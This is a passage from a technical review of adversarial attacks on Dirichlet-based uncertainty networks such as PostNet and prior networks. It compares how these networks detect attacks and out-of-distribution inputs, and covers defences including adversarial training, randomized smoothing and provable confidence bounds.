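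A given radius changes each value less when spread evenly over more values. A radius of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of the 255 brightness steps. The same radius spread evenly over the 49 measurements of Sensorless Drive changes each one by 0.07.

Kopetzki and colleagues compared PostNet, a prior network with the reverse-KL loss, ensemble distillation and evidential deep learning. Only the prior network trained with outliers, which were CIFAR-100 images for CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST images for MNIST, and one left-out class for each of the two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless Drive. PostNet's three inventors all took part in the study, so it is unlikely to be biased against PostNet.

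### Certainty after a label attack

Without an attack, Dirichlet networks are usually more certain when they are right. To test whether this holds under attack, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked every test input and measured how well high certainty identified the predictions that were still correct. The table gives AUC-PR on CIFAR-10, with correct predictions as the positives. Ranking predictions at random would give an AUC-PR equal to the accuracy, and the lowest possible AUC-PR also depends on the accuracy.

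| Network | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Guessing at radius 0.5 | Lowest possible at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 98.7% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| Prior network | 92.9% | 37.6% | 54.0% | 33.9% |
| Ensemble distillation | 97.6% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Evidential deep learning | 97.9% | 10.2% | 11.5% | 6.0% |

Much of PostNet's fall from 98.7% to 7.8%, the most striking of the four, reflects its fall in accuracy, so comparing the scores with guessing is more informative. All four networks scored below guessing. PostNet and the prior network came close to the lowest possible score, which means that nearly all their remaining correct predictions were less certain than their errors. A system that answered only when certain would have kept the errors and rejected the correct predictions.

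The prior network had the highest accuracy under attack, but its certainty scores were the first to stop separating correct predictions from wrong ones. At radius 0.1, it still classified 77.8% of the images correctly, but its AUC-PR was 77.7%, no better than random scores, whose AUC-PR would about equal the accuracy. At radius 0.2, ensemble distillation still had an AUC-PR of 78.3%, with an accuracy of 59.1%.

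The way a label attack works probably explains why certainty ends up worse than guessing. Suppose a network sets $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, and its raw outputs for a photograph of a cat are 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Ignoring the other classes, the precision is about 406. The attack lowers the "cat" output and raises the "dog" output, so halfway through both are 3.5 and the precision is only 66. If the attack continues until the outputs are 1 and 6, the precision returns to 406, but for the wrong class. Images that the attack fails to flip stop short of the midpoint, still correctly classified but with low precision, while those it flips can move well past the midpoint and end up misclassified with high precision.

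The paper labels the CIFAR-10 scores as differential entropy, but they are probably precision scores. They are identical to the precision scores in the appendix, which lists different differential entropy values for the same unattacked images. The mislabeling would make little difference to the conclusion.

Results on the other datasets varied widely. On MNIST, an attack of radius 0.5 lowered each network's accuracy by less than three points, and AUC-PR stayed above 96%. On Sensorless Drive, a radius of only 0.1 cut accuracy from at least 98% to between 12% and 35%, and all four networks again scored worse than guessing.

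### Does uncertainty reveal the attack?

It isn't obvious whether a Dirichlet network should react to attacked inputs. They don't come from the natural distribution of the data, so one might expect the network's uncertainty to rise as the attack grows. However, Charpentier (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the study, argues that networks should ideally be unaffected by these perturbations, because people usually can't see them and they don't alter what an image shows. On this view, failing to detect an attack is harmless as long as the prediction stays correct.

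Kopetzki and colleagues mixed attacked inputs with their originals and tested whether uncertainty could be used to tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, random guessing gives an AUC-PR of 50%, and the lowest possible score is 30.7%.

| Dataset | Network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PostNet | 63.4% | 66.9% | 42.1% | 32.9% | 31.6% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Prior network | 53.3% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 49.2% | 42.2% | 35.4% |
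| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble distillation | 55.8% | 60.5% | 57.3% | 38.7% | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Evidential deep learning | 48.4% | 46.9% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 44.5% | 42.5% |
| MNIST | Prior network | 67.7% | 83.2% | 97.1% | 96.7% | 92.1% | 82.9% |
| Sensorless Drive | PostNet | 47.7% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 48.5% | 85.0% | 99.0% |

On CIFAR-10, three of the networks detected attacks best at a radius of 0.2, but even there they did only slightly better than guessing. At radius 4, PostNet rated almost every attacked image as more familiar than the originals. The dip in precision would make detection improve and then worsen as attacks get stronger, since a moderate attack leaves many images between two classes and a strong one pushes them well into the wrong class. In one example, a frog image that had been classified correctly was classified as a deer or a bird after attacks, with precision about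 as high as before or higher.

On MNIST at radius 2, the prior network still classified 75% of the digits correctly, and its uncertainty could be used to detect the attack with an AUC-PR of 92.1%. A system that abstained on the images it detected as attacked could have avoided many of the errors. Kopetzki and colleagues' conclusion that none of the networks can detect these attacks is therefore too strong for MNIST.

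PostNet's detection score of 99.0% on Sensorless Drive at radius 4 is less impressive than it looks. A perturbation of that radius isn't small, since it changes each measurement by an average of more than half its range. The attack also missed a better option. Every change allowed at radius 0.5 is also allowed at radius 4, and the radius-0.5 attack cut PostNet's accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 11.3% at radius 4, and its detection score to 36.9%. The high score therefore shows that PostNet detects a poorly optimized attack. The larger steps probably moved the latent positions to a region where every class had almost no density. Both the prediction and the loss are nearly flat there, so the attack had little gradient to guide it back.

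Testing with a weak attack, such as the one-step attack, can make a detector look much better than it is. On Sensorless Drive at radius 0.1, PostNet detected the one-step attack with an AUC-PR of 98.4%, compared with 47.7% for the repeated steps, although the one-step attack also reduced accuracy to below 20%.

Changing the score doesn't reliably help. With mutual information instead of precision, PostNet's detection on CIFAR-10 at radius 4 rose to 80.7%, but its detection on MNIST at radius 0.5 fell from 92.6% to 36.7%. Rounding errors may have affected these results, and may also be a problem when NatPN uses this score.

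### Making house numbers look familiar

In the remaining test, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked OOD detection directly. In one version, they changed the SVHN house numbers to lower the models' uncertainty about them and left the CIFAR-10 photographs alone. In the other, they changed the photographs to raise the models' uncertainty. The table shows the effect at radius 0.5, with differential entropy as both the attack's target and the detection score. For AUC-PR, CIFAR-10 images are evidently the positives, so random guessing would score 27.8%.

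| Network | AUC-PR, no attack | AUC-PR, SVHN attacked | AUC-PR, CIFAR-10 attacked | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, SVHN attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8% | 23.3% | 22.4% | 87.0% | 33.5% |
| Prior network | 54.4% | 19.5% | 17.9% | 62.4% | 14.8% |
| Ensemble distillation | 82.8% | 20.8% | 28.9% | 87.0% | 26.2% |
| Evidential deep learning | 80.3% | 34.6% | 21.7% | 88.0% | 47.9% |

Every AUROC in the last column is below 50%, so the attacked house numbers tended to look more familiar than the photographs. PostNet's AUROC had already fallen to 71.0% at radius 0.1, which changes each pixel value by less than half a brightness step on average. At radius 4, the prior network and ensemble distillation both had an AUC-PR of 15.4%, the lowest possible, whichever images the researchers attacked.

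Evidential deep learning trains without outliers and has no density term, yet it had the best result when the house-number images were attacked. That doesn't make it the most robust method, because when the attack targeted precision and precision was also the uncertainty score, its AUROC fell from 61.2% to 16.8%, while PostNet's fell from 87.4% to 30.1%.

If a system hands difficult cases to a person, an attack that makes unfamiliar inputs look familiar would suppress warnings the person needs. The opposite attack, which makes familiar inputs look unfamiliar, would produce false alarms that could overwhelm the person or lead them to ignore the system.

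### Why the density term does not help

PostNet's flow can be accurate and still give an attacked house number high evidence, because the attack moves the latent position. If $f$ is the encoder, $z = f(x)$ the latent position and $J_f(x)$ the matrix of the encoder's derivatives, then

$$\nabla_x \ln P(f(x)) = J_f(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z \ln P(z).$$

The gradient on the right points in the latent direction in which the density rises fastest, and the matrix converts that direction into a change to the pixels. An attacker who makes this change moves the image to a latent position with higher density. The flow correctly assigns a high density there, so fitting the density more accurately would not prevent the attack.

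A small movement in latent space is often enough to give an unfamiliar input high evidence. Suppose a class has 5,000 training examples and its density in a one-dimensional latent space is a standard normal distribution. An unfamiliar image at $z = 5$ receives evidence of only 0.007, but at $z = 1$ it would receive about 1,210. If the encoder stretches distances eightfold in the relevant direction, an input change of 0.5 can move the image from $z = 5$ to $z = 1$.

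PostNet's certainty budget and its guarantee of low evidence far from the data don't rule out small perturbations fooling its uncertainty. The budget doesn't limit how far a small change to the input can move an image in the latent space, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacked photograph because it remains very close to a normal one. Limiting how much the encoder stretches distances would make the attack harder, but PostNet's loss doesn't impose this limit.

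### What the outliers changed

A prior network has a similar gap, because its loss doesn't directly constrain the precision on images that differ from the outliers by tiny, carefully chosen changes. Even if the network gives a training outlier a precision close to that of a flat Dirichlet, it could make a very confident prediction for an image half a unit away.

Training the prior network with outliers may have made label attacks on it somewhat harder. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 54.0%, while none of the other models exceeded 20.5%. Charpentier suggests that training with outliers may work as a kind of robust training. But at the same radius, the prior network had no such advantage on the tabular data, where it had also trained with outliers. On Sensorless Drive, its accuracy was 1.2%, compared with 11.2% for evidential deep learning. If outliers caused the benefit, it therefore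 depended on the data or on which outliers the researchers chose.

Uncertainty attacks on MNIST also provide evidence against the idea that training on outliers explains robustness. Kopetzki and colleagues attacked images of Japanese characters at radius 0.5 to make them look familiar to networks trained on digits. The prior network's AUC-PR dropped only from 99.6% to 98.0%, but ensemble distillation, which used no outliers, did just as well (99.3% to 98.3%). PostNet fell from 94.5% to 82.1%, so its density term did not make it more robust than either of these methods on this dataset. Evidential deep learning did much worse, falling from 69.0% to 39.4%.

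The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence of how a well-trained prior network would withstand uncertainty attacks. Even before the attack, the network tested separated house numbers from photographs with an AUROC of only 62.4%, far below what Malinin and Gales achieved with the same loss and outliers. Batch normalization in its VGG16 architecture may again be the cause. Larger perturbations might be needed to reverse the ranking in a network that starts with a wider margin between the two datasets.

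### Do other methods do any better?

Almost any network arguably fails under attack unless its developers have trained it to resist, so this weakness may not be specific to Dirichlet networks. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, describe the lack of robustness as an inherent problem of convolutional networks, the standard type for images. Kopetzki and colleagues compared Dirichlet networks only with one another, so their study can't show whether these networks are easier or harder to fool than an ordinary classifier or an ensemble.

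Later attacks on other methods support the objection. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv) describes an attack that makes a network more confident in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones. The attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones without changing any predicted class, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal it.

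*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) considers attackers who don't care whether the prediction is correct and want to disrupt whatever uses the uncertainty estimate, such as another program or a human operator. The paper develops attacks on several conceptually different ways of estimating uncertainty. It also points out that attackers can evade uncertainty-based detectors by lowering the uncertainty while changing the prediction. The label attacks of Kopetzki and colleagues didn't attempt this, so their results probably overstate how well detection would work against a determined attacker.

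*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) suggests comparing methods by their "uncertainty span", the range between the lowest and highest uncertainty that an attacker can produce for an input. Comparing Dirichlet networks and ensembles this way, with the same architecture and equally strong attacks, would address the objection directly.

The objection is partly fair, but the uncertainty still isn't safe to rely on. An attacker who can change the input has a reason to disable a safeguard that detects unfamiliar inputs. How much this matters depends on the application. People have reasons to manipulate images that a fraud detector or content filter will check, but they are unlikely to calculate perturbations for a motor's current sensors.

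### Recent evidential networks

More recent work has not solved the problem. Charpentier's thesis describes robust uncertainty under attack as "still unsolved", and Sournac and colleagues list confident errors on attacked inputs as a weakness of both ordinary and evidential classifiers. They also tested many methods designed to keep predictions correct under attack, and several improved accuracy but made uncertainty worse at separating errors from correct predictions. Similarly, the prior network on CIFAR-10 had the highest accuracy under attack, but its certainty was worse than guessing.

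*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* tested whether the uncertainty of an evidential network trained on CIFAR-100 would reveal the one-step label attack. The results depended on how strongly the loss penalised evidence for the wrong classes. Success in this test would not show that the network can also detect attacks with repeated steps, since PostNet had a near-perfect score against the same type of one-step attack on Sensorless Drive but failed against repeated steps.

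Strong attacks on CIFAR-10 images led PostNet to assign them more evidence, but some researchers still assume that attacked inputs will receive less. *AEGIS* (2026) makes this assumption because attacked inputs often lie outside the training distribution. It describes a system for detecting attacks on cameras and other vision sensors, with an evidential network as the final stage. The assumption may be more reasonable there, because the network receives features that measure instability and learns to sort inputs into six adversarial categories. High uncertainty could then indicate a kind of attack missing from its training data. But an attacker who knows how the detector works can target its uncertainty too, so a convincing test would have to include attacks designed to do so.

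## Can training or certification make their uncertainty robust?

Training can make a Dirichlet network's uncertainty harder to attack, but researchers have yet to show one whose OOD detection survives strong attacks on colour photographs. Training on adversarial examples helps against similar attacks, mostly by increasing the computation an attacker needs. Certificates can prove that a network's decision won't change within a certain distance of an input, but that decision may be wrong. The most useful guarantees of low confidence on unfamiliar inputs come from methods that train ordinary classifiers on outliers.

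### Adversarial examples as outliers

The outliers used to train a prior network can include adversarial examples. Malinin and Gales (2018) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They treated natural images as a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. An adversarial perturbation probably moves an image off that surface. CIFAR-100 photographs lie on the surface too, so training on them can't prepare the network for images off it. They therefore trained one prior network with CIFAR-100 as its outliers and another with CIFAR-100 plus adversarial examples from the one-step attack at random strengths.

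An attack counted as successful only if it both changed the predicted class and escaped detection. The detector's threshold was set where this success rate equalled the share of unattacked images that the detector wrongly rejected. For ten-step attacks, the success rate peaked at over 90% against an ordinary classifier and against dropout, about 80% against the first prior network, and about 15% against the second. Training on adversarial examples did not reduce accuracy.

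In 2019, Malinin and Gales changed the target for adversarial examples from a flat Dirichlet to a wide one that still favours the correct class. With ten classes, a normal image might have a target evidence of 100 for the correct class, which gives a precision of 110 and assigns that class a probability of 92%. The attacked version might have a target evidence of 1, which gives a precision of 11 and assigns the correct class a probability of 18%. The network thus learns to classify the attacked image correctly while signalling the attack through low precision.

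They tested this network with an attack designed to evade the detector by swapping the probabilities of the two most likely classes and leaving the rest unchanged. This changes the prediction but not its entropy. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 30 out of 255, which is a large allowance. After 1,000 attack steps, the joint success rate on CIFAR-10 was 25% for the prior network and 50% for the alternatives, which included an ordinary classifier with standard adversarial training. A rate of 50% means that the attack always changed the prediction and detection was no better than guessing. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

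Even 25% is too high for most uses, because a system that stopped three quarters of the attacks would also reject a quarter of its normal images. The attack also needed far more steps to get past the prior network than past the others, so the defence works partly by making attacks take more computation, but 1,000 steps on a small image do not take much.

A better attack might do more damage. The detection score was mutual information, which depends on precision, but the attack was designed to preserve only the class probabilities. Malinin and Gales also tried an attack designed to preserve the whole Dirichlet, but found it harder to optimise and less effective. A damaging perturbation may still exist even if an attack struggles to find it. Sournac and colleagues warn that gradient masking, where a network's gradients give the attack no useful direction, can make the network look more robust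 than it is.

### Does training on one attack protect against others?

Training on the one-step examples protected against attacks with repeated steps, so the network learned more than the exact perturbations it was shown. But all these attacks limited the largest change to any single pixel value. Malinin and Gales left open how well the network would detect attacks that limit the total change instead, which can alter a few pixels a lot.

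Training on adversarial examples also did little to improve the detection of unfamiliar images. When the 2018 experiment added them, AUROC stayed at 98.5% on house numbers and rose from 94.6% to 95.1% on LSUN and from 94.6% to 94.9% on TinyImageNet. Likewise, training with CIFAR-100 photographs as the only outliers gave only slight protection against attacks with repeated steps.

A prior network therefore seems to depend on the attacks used in its training, much as it depends on its training outliers. Developers can generate as many adversarial examples as they like, whereas they have to find unfamiliar photographs. But an attacker can choose a method after training ends. The adversarial examples in these experiments were also altered versions of familiar images, so they did not directly train the network on unfamiliar images, such as house numbers, that someone has altered to look familiar.

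### Certifying a verdict with noise

Kopetzki and colleagues trained Dirichlet networks on three kinds of altered input: label attacks, uncertainty attacks and random noise. To avoid judging the results by one particular attack, the 2020 version of their study used randomized smoothing, which turns a detector into a new one with a provable radius of stability:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each.
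2. Run the network on every copy and compare its differential entropy with a threshold, which gives a verdict of "ID" or "OOD".
3. Take the majority verdict, and use the votes to calculate a cautious lower bound $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy receives it.
4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

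This works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. After a shift of length $r$, the majority verdict still has a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which exceeds one half as long as $r$ is below $R$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is 0.23. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical length of about 5.5, which is much larger than the change it protects against.

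The table shows the results for noise of 0.1. The first number in each cell is the share of CIFAR-10 photographs certified as ID, and the second is the share of SVHN house numbers certified as OOD.

| Network | Ordinary training | Trained on label attacks | Trained on uncertainty attacks | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 83.2% / 3.7% | 99.8% / 0.0% | 1.1% / 99.2% | 1.5% / 97.5% |
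| PostNet | 23.6% / 99.3% | 22.2% / 99.4% | 30.3% / 94.9% | 63.3% / 93.4% |
| Ensemble distillation | 63.7% / 27.9% | 49.0% / 45.4% | 37.1% / 81.5% | 68.6% / 86.3% |
| Evidential deep learning | 53.2% / 54.9% | 29.4% / 96.6% | 38.6% / 77.9% | 58.9% / 92.9% |

A detector that labels every input "ID" would score 100% on ID inputs and 0% on OOD inputs, an average of 50%. The prior network's average was never noticeably better than 50%. Robust training only switched the network between accepting and rejecting nearly all inputs. Training on attacks also did little for PostNet.

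Training on noise raised the average of the two shares by 17 points for PostNet, 22 for evidential deep learning and 32 for ensemble distillation, so it did more than trade one share for the other. This makes sense because smoothing gives the network noisy images, and only this kind of training had prepared it for them. Still, all three networks certified far fewer photographs than house numbers.

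### Certified but wrong

A certificate proves only that a verdict is stable, so a wrong verdict can be certified too. In one test with ordinary training and noise of 0.1, 74.9% of PostNet's verdicts were certified and wrong, with an average radius of 0.17. That share and the 23.6% of photographs certified as in-distribution add up to almost 100%, so the test evidently covered only CIFAR-10 photographs. The smoothed PostNet therefore rejected three quarters of its familiar images, and no change within the certified radius could make it accept them.

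Kopetzki and colleagues consider such cases worse than adversarial examples. These errors occur on unaltered photographs, whereas an adversarial example requires an attacker. Their robust training did not consistently reduce these errors.

The size of the radius can be just as misleading, because a detector that accepts every input is perfectly stable. At noise of 0.5, the prior network trained on uncertainty attacks certified 100% of the photographs as ID but none of the house numbers as OOD. Its average radius on the photographs was 1.91, and no network in the study had a larger one.

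### How much is the threshold to blame?

Kopetzki and colleagues chose a single threshold for each network to maximise its accuracy at separating ID from OOD images in a validation set. Moving the threshold would certify more images of one kind and fewer of the other, so part of the imbalance comes from this choice. The prior network separated the two datasets poorly even without noise. For such a detector, very different thresholds can give similar accuracy, and a small change in training could move the best threshold from one extreme to the other.

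Noise can also push scores across a threshold. When the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5, PostNet with ordinary training rejected every image, while the prior network with ordinary training accepted them all. PostNet's rejections are reasonable, because a photograph with that much noise is unfamiliar. Choosing a threshold for each noise level might balance acceptances and rejections better, but it couldn't separate overlapping scores.

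The 2021 version of the study avoids thresholds. It uses the median differential entropy of the noisy copies as the score and calculates how far an attack of a given size could move that median. In the worst case, every familiar image gets its highest possible uncertainty and every unfamiliar one its lowest. The AUC-PR in that case is a guaranteed minimum. These are the results Charpentier reports in his thesis for attacks that make house numbers look familiar to networks with ordinary training:

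| Smoothed network | No attack, measured | Radius 0.1, guaranteed | Radius 0.1, measured | Radius 0.5, guaranteed | Radius 0.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 82.7% | 35.1% | 56.8% | 30.7% | 50.7% |
| Prior network | 53.1% | 33.6% | 43.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Ensemble distillation | 75.8% | 35.6% | 46.2% | 31.1% | 58.8% |
| Evidential deep learning | 87.1% | 34.1% | 58.8% | 31.7% | 60.5% |

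The tests used equal numbers of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, so guessing would score 50% and the lowest possible score is 30.7%. Even at radius 0.1, the guarantees are at most five points above that minimum, so they are nearly worthless.

The measured scores overstate the benefit of smoothing because guessing would score higher in the smoothed test than in the undefended one. At radius 0.5, smoothing raised PostNet's score from 23.3%, slightly worse than the 27.8% expected from guessing, to 50.7%, about as good as guessing in the smoothed test. At radius 0.1, the undefended PostNet scored 60.5%, more than twice the chance level, while the smoothed one was less than seven points above chance. Smoothing seems to stop strong attacks from reversing the ranking but to worsen detection under weak ones.

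Adding adversarial training to the smoothing made little further difference. These numbers fit Charpentier's later retrospective, which calls the improvements from both defences small, better than they fit the abstract of the 2021 version, which describes the gain from median smoothing as significant.

### Proving that confidence is low

Other researchers have built the guarantee into the classifier. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine an ordinary classifier with two density models, one for the training data and one for outliers. If $\eta_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$, the combined prediction is

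$$\hat p_c(x) = r(x)\,\eta_c(x) + \frac{1-r(x)}{C}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

This is the same $r(x)$ that determines the precision of an ideal prior network, with $\lambda$ as the outlier weight. A prior network has to learn $r(x)$ from examples, but here two mixtures of 100 normal distributions calculate it directly from the pixels. Such mixtures are less flexible than normalizing flows, but simple formulas bound their values everywhere.

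The first guarantee is that predictions approach equal class probabilities far from the data, provided every component of the outlier mixture is wider than every component of the data mixture. This holds because the outlier density then dominates far from the data in every direction. The theorem gives an explicit distance at which the prediction is within a chosen tolerance of equal probabilities, whereas NatPN's theorem only describes the limit. Feature collapse can't weaken the guarantee, because the method measures distance between the images themselves.

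The second guarantee covers a whole ball around an input. Let $b$ be an upper bound on the data density anywhere in the ball, divided by a lower bound on the outlier density there. Then no class probability in the ball can exceed

$$\frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{1 + C\,b/\lambda}{1 + b/\lambda}.$$

With ten classes, $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0.011$, the limit is 11%, barely above the 10% of an even split. Meinke and Hein took balls around random noise images where roughly this guarantee holds, and searched them for points where other OOD detectors were confident. Each of those detectors failed on at least one dataset, even though plain noise should be easy to recognise.

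The method requires outliers. Meinke and Hein used a collection of 80 million small web images, and uniform noise is an alternative when no suitable images exist. The guarantee for a ball around an input is only useful where the outlier density is much higher than the data density. A mixture of normal distributions over pixels may not separate house numbers from animal photographs well, so a low confidence limit around random noise doesn't imply a low one around a house number.

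The same idea would work for a Dirichlet network. If its concentration parameters were $1 + v\,r(x)\,\eta_c(x)$, with $r(x)$ from the two mixtures, its precision in the ball could not exceed $C + v\,b/(b+\lambda)$. For a target evidence $v$ of 100 and the numbers above, this bound is 11.1, close to a flat Dirichlet's precision of 10.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, derive a guaranteed upper limit on a classifier's confidence from the network itself. They use interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel could take under attack and calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer. For example, if one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges at the last layer limit how confident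 the classifier can be under any allowed change to the image. Training lowers that limit around outliers. The guarantees extended to OOD data that was not among the training outliers, with little loss of accuracy.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes a method that guarantees low confidence around OOD images and also lowers confidence far from the data. It reports almost no loss in accuracy or ordinary OOD detection. This guarantee is closer to what a safeguard needs than a certificate of stability, which shows only that the decision won't change.

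Kopetzki and colleagues object that these methods limit only class probabilities, which they regard as a measure of ambiguity between classes. Low class probabilities are enough for a system that only has to decide whether to abstain, but a system that must distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones would also need a limit on precision. Limits on confidence around OOD inputs also don't prevent attacks that cause false alarms on familiar inputs.

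### Keeping the evidence steady

Sournac and colleagues' evidential adversarial training (2026) searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the concentration parameters, then penalises that change. A second loss term trains the network on the clean images and discourages evidence for the wrong classes. Malinin and Gales had taken the opposite approach, teaching the network to lower its evidence on attacked images.

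Sournac and colleagues prove that if no $\ln\alpha_c$ changes by more than $\rho$, the precision changes by at most a factor of $e^{\rho}$ and each class probability by at most a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. Such a limit can prevent confident errors. The cat photograph from earlier has $\ln\alpha$ values of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and a precision of about 406. An attack that can change each value by only 2.5 can at best produce a tie. An attack that can change each by 3 can lower "cat" to 3 and raise "dog" to 4. The prediction is then "dog", but with a precision of 75 and a probability of 73%, compared with 99% for the original "cat".

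Training doesn't guarantee any particular $\rho$ for a new image, so it doesn't provide a certificate, and the evidence for the method is experimental. On CIFAR-10, Sournac and colleagues compared the method with earlier defences on clean images and under AutoAttack, a strong standard collection of label attacks. The method achieved a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking.

That is progress on recognising errors, but it doesn't show whether the networks detect OOD inputs. The benchmark covers clean, attacked and corrupted images, but not house numbers altered to look like familiar photographs. The abstention score is predictive entropy, which ignores the Dirichlet's precision, so the comparison also doesn't show whether precision has become a reliable warning.

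The training settings may also matter. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* reports that adversarial training of evidential networks is sensitive to how strongly the loss penalises evidence for the wrong classes, and can become ineffective. Sournac and colleagues use a loss with such a penalty. A stricter test would vary the penalty's weight and attack the precision directly, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.
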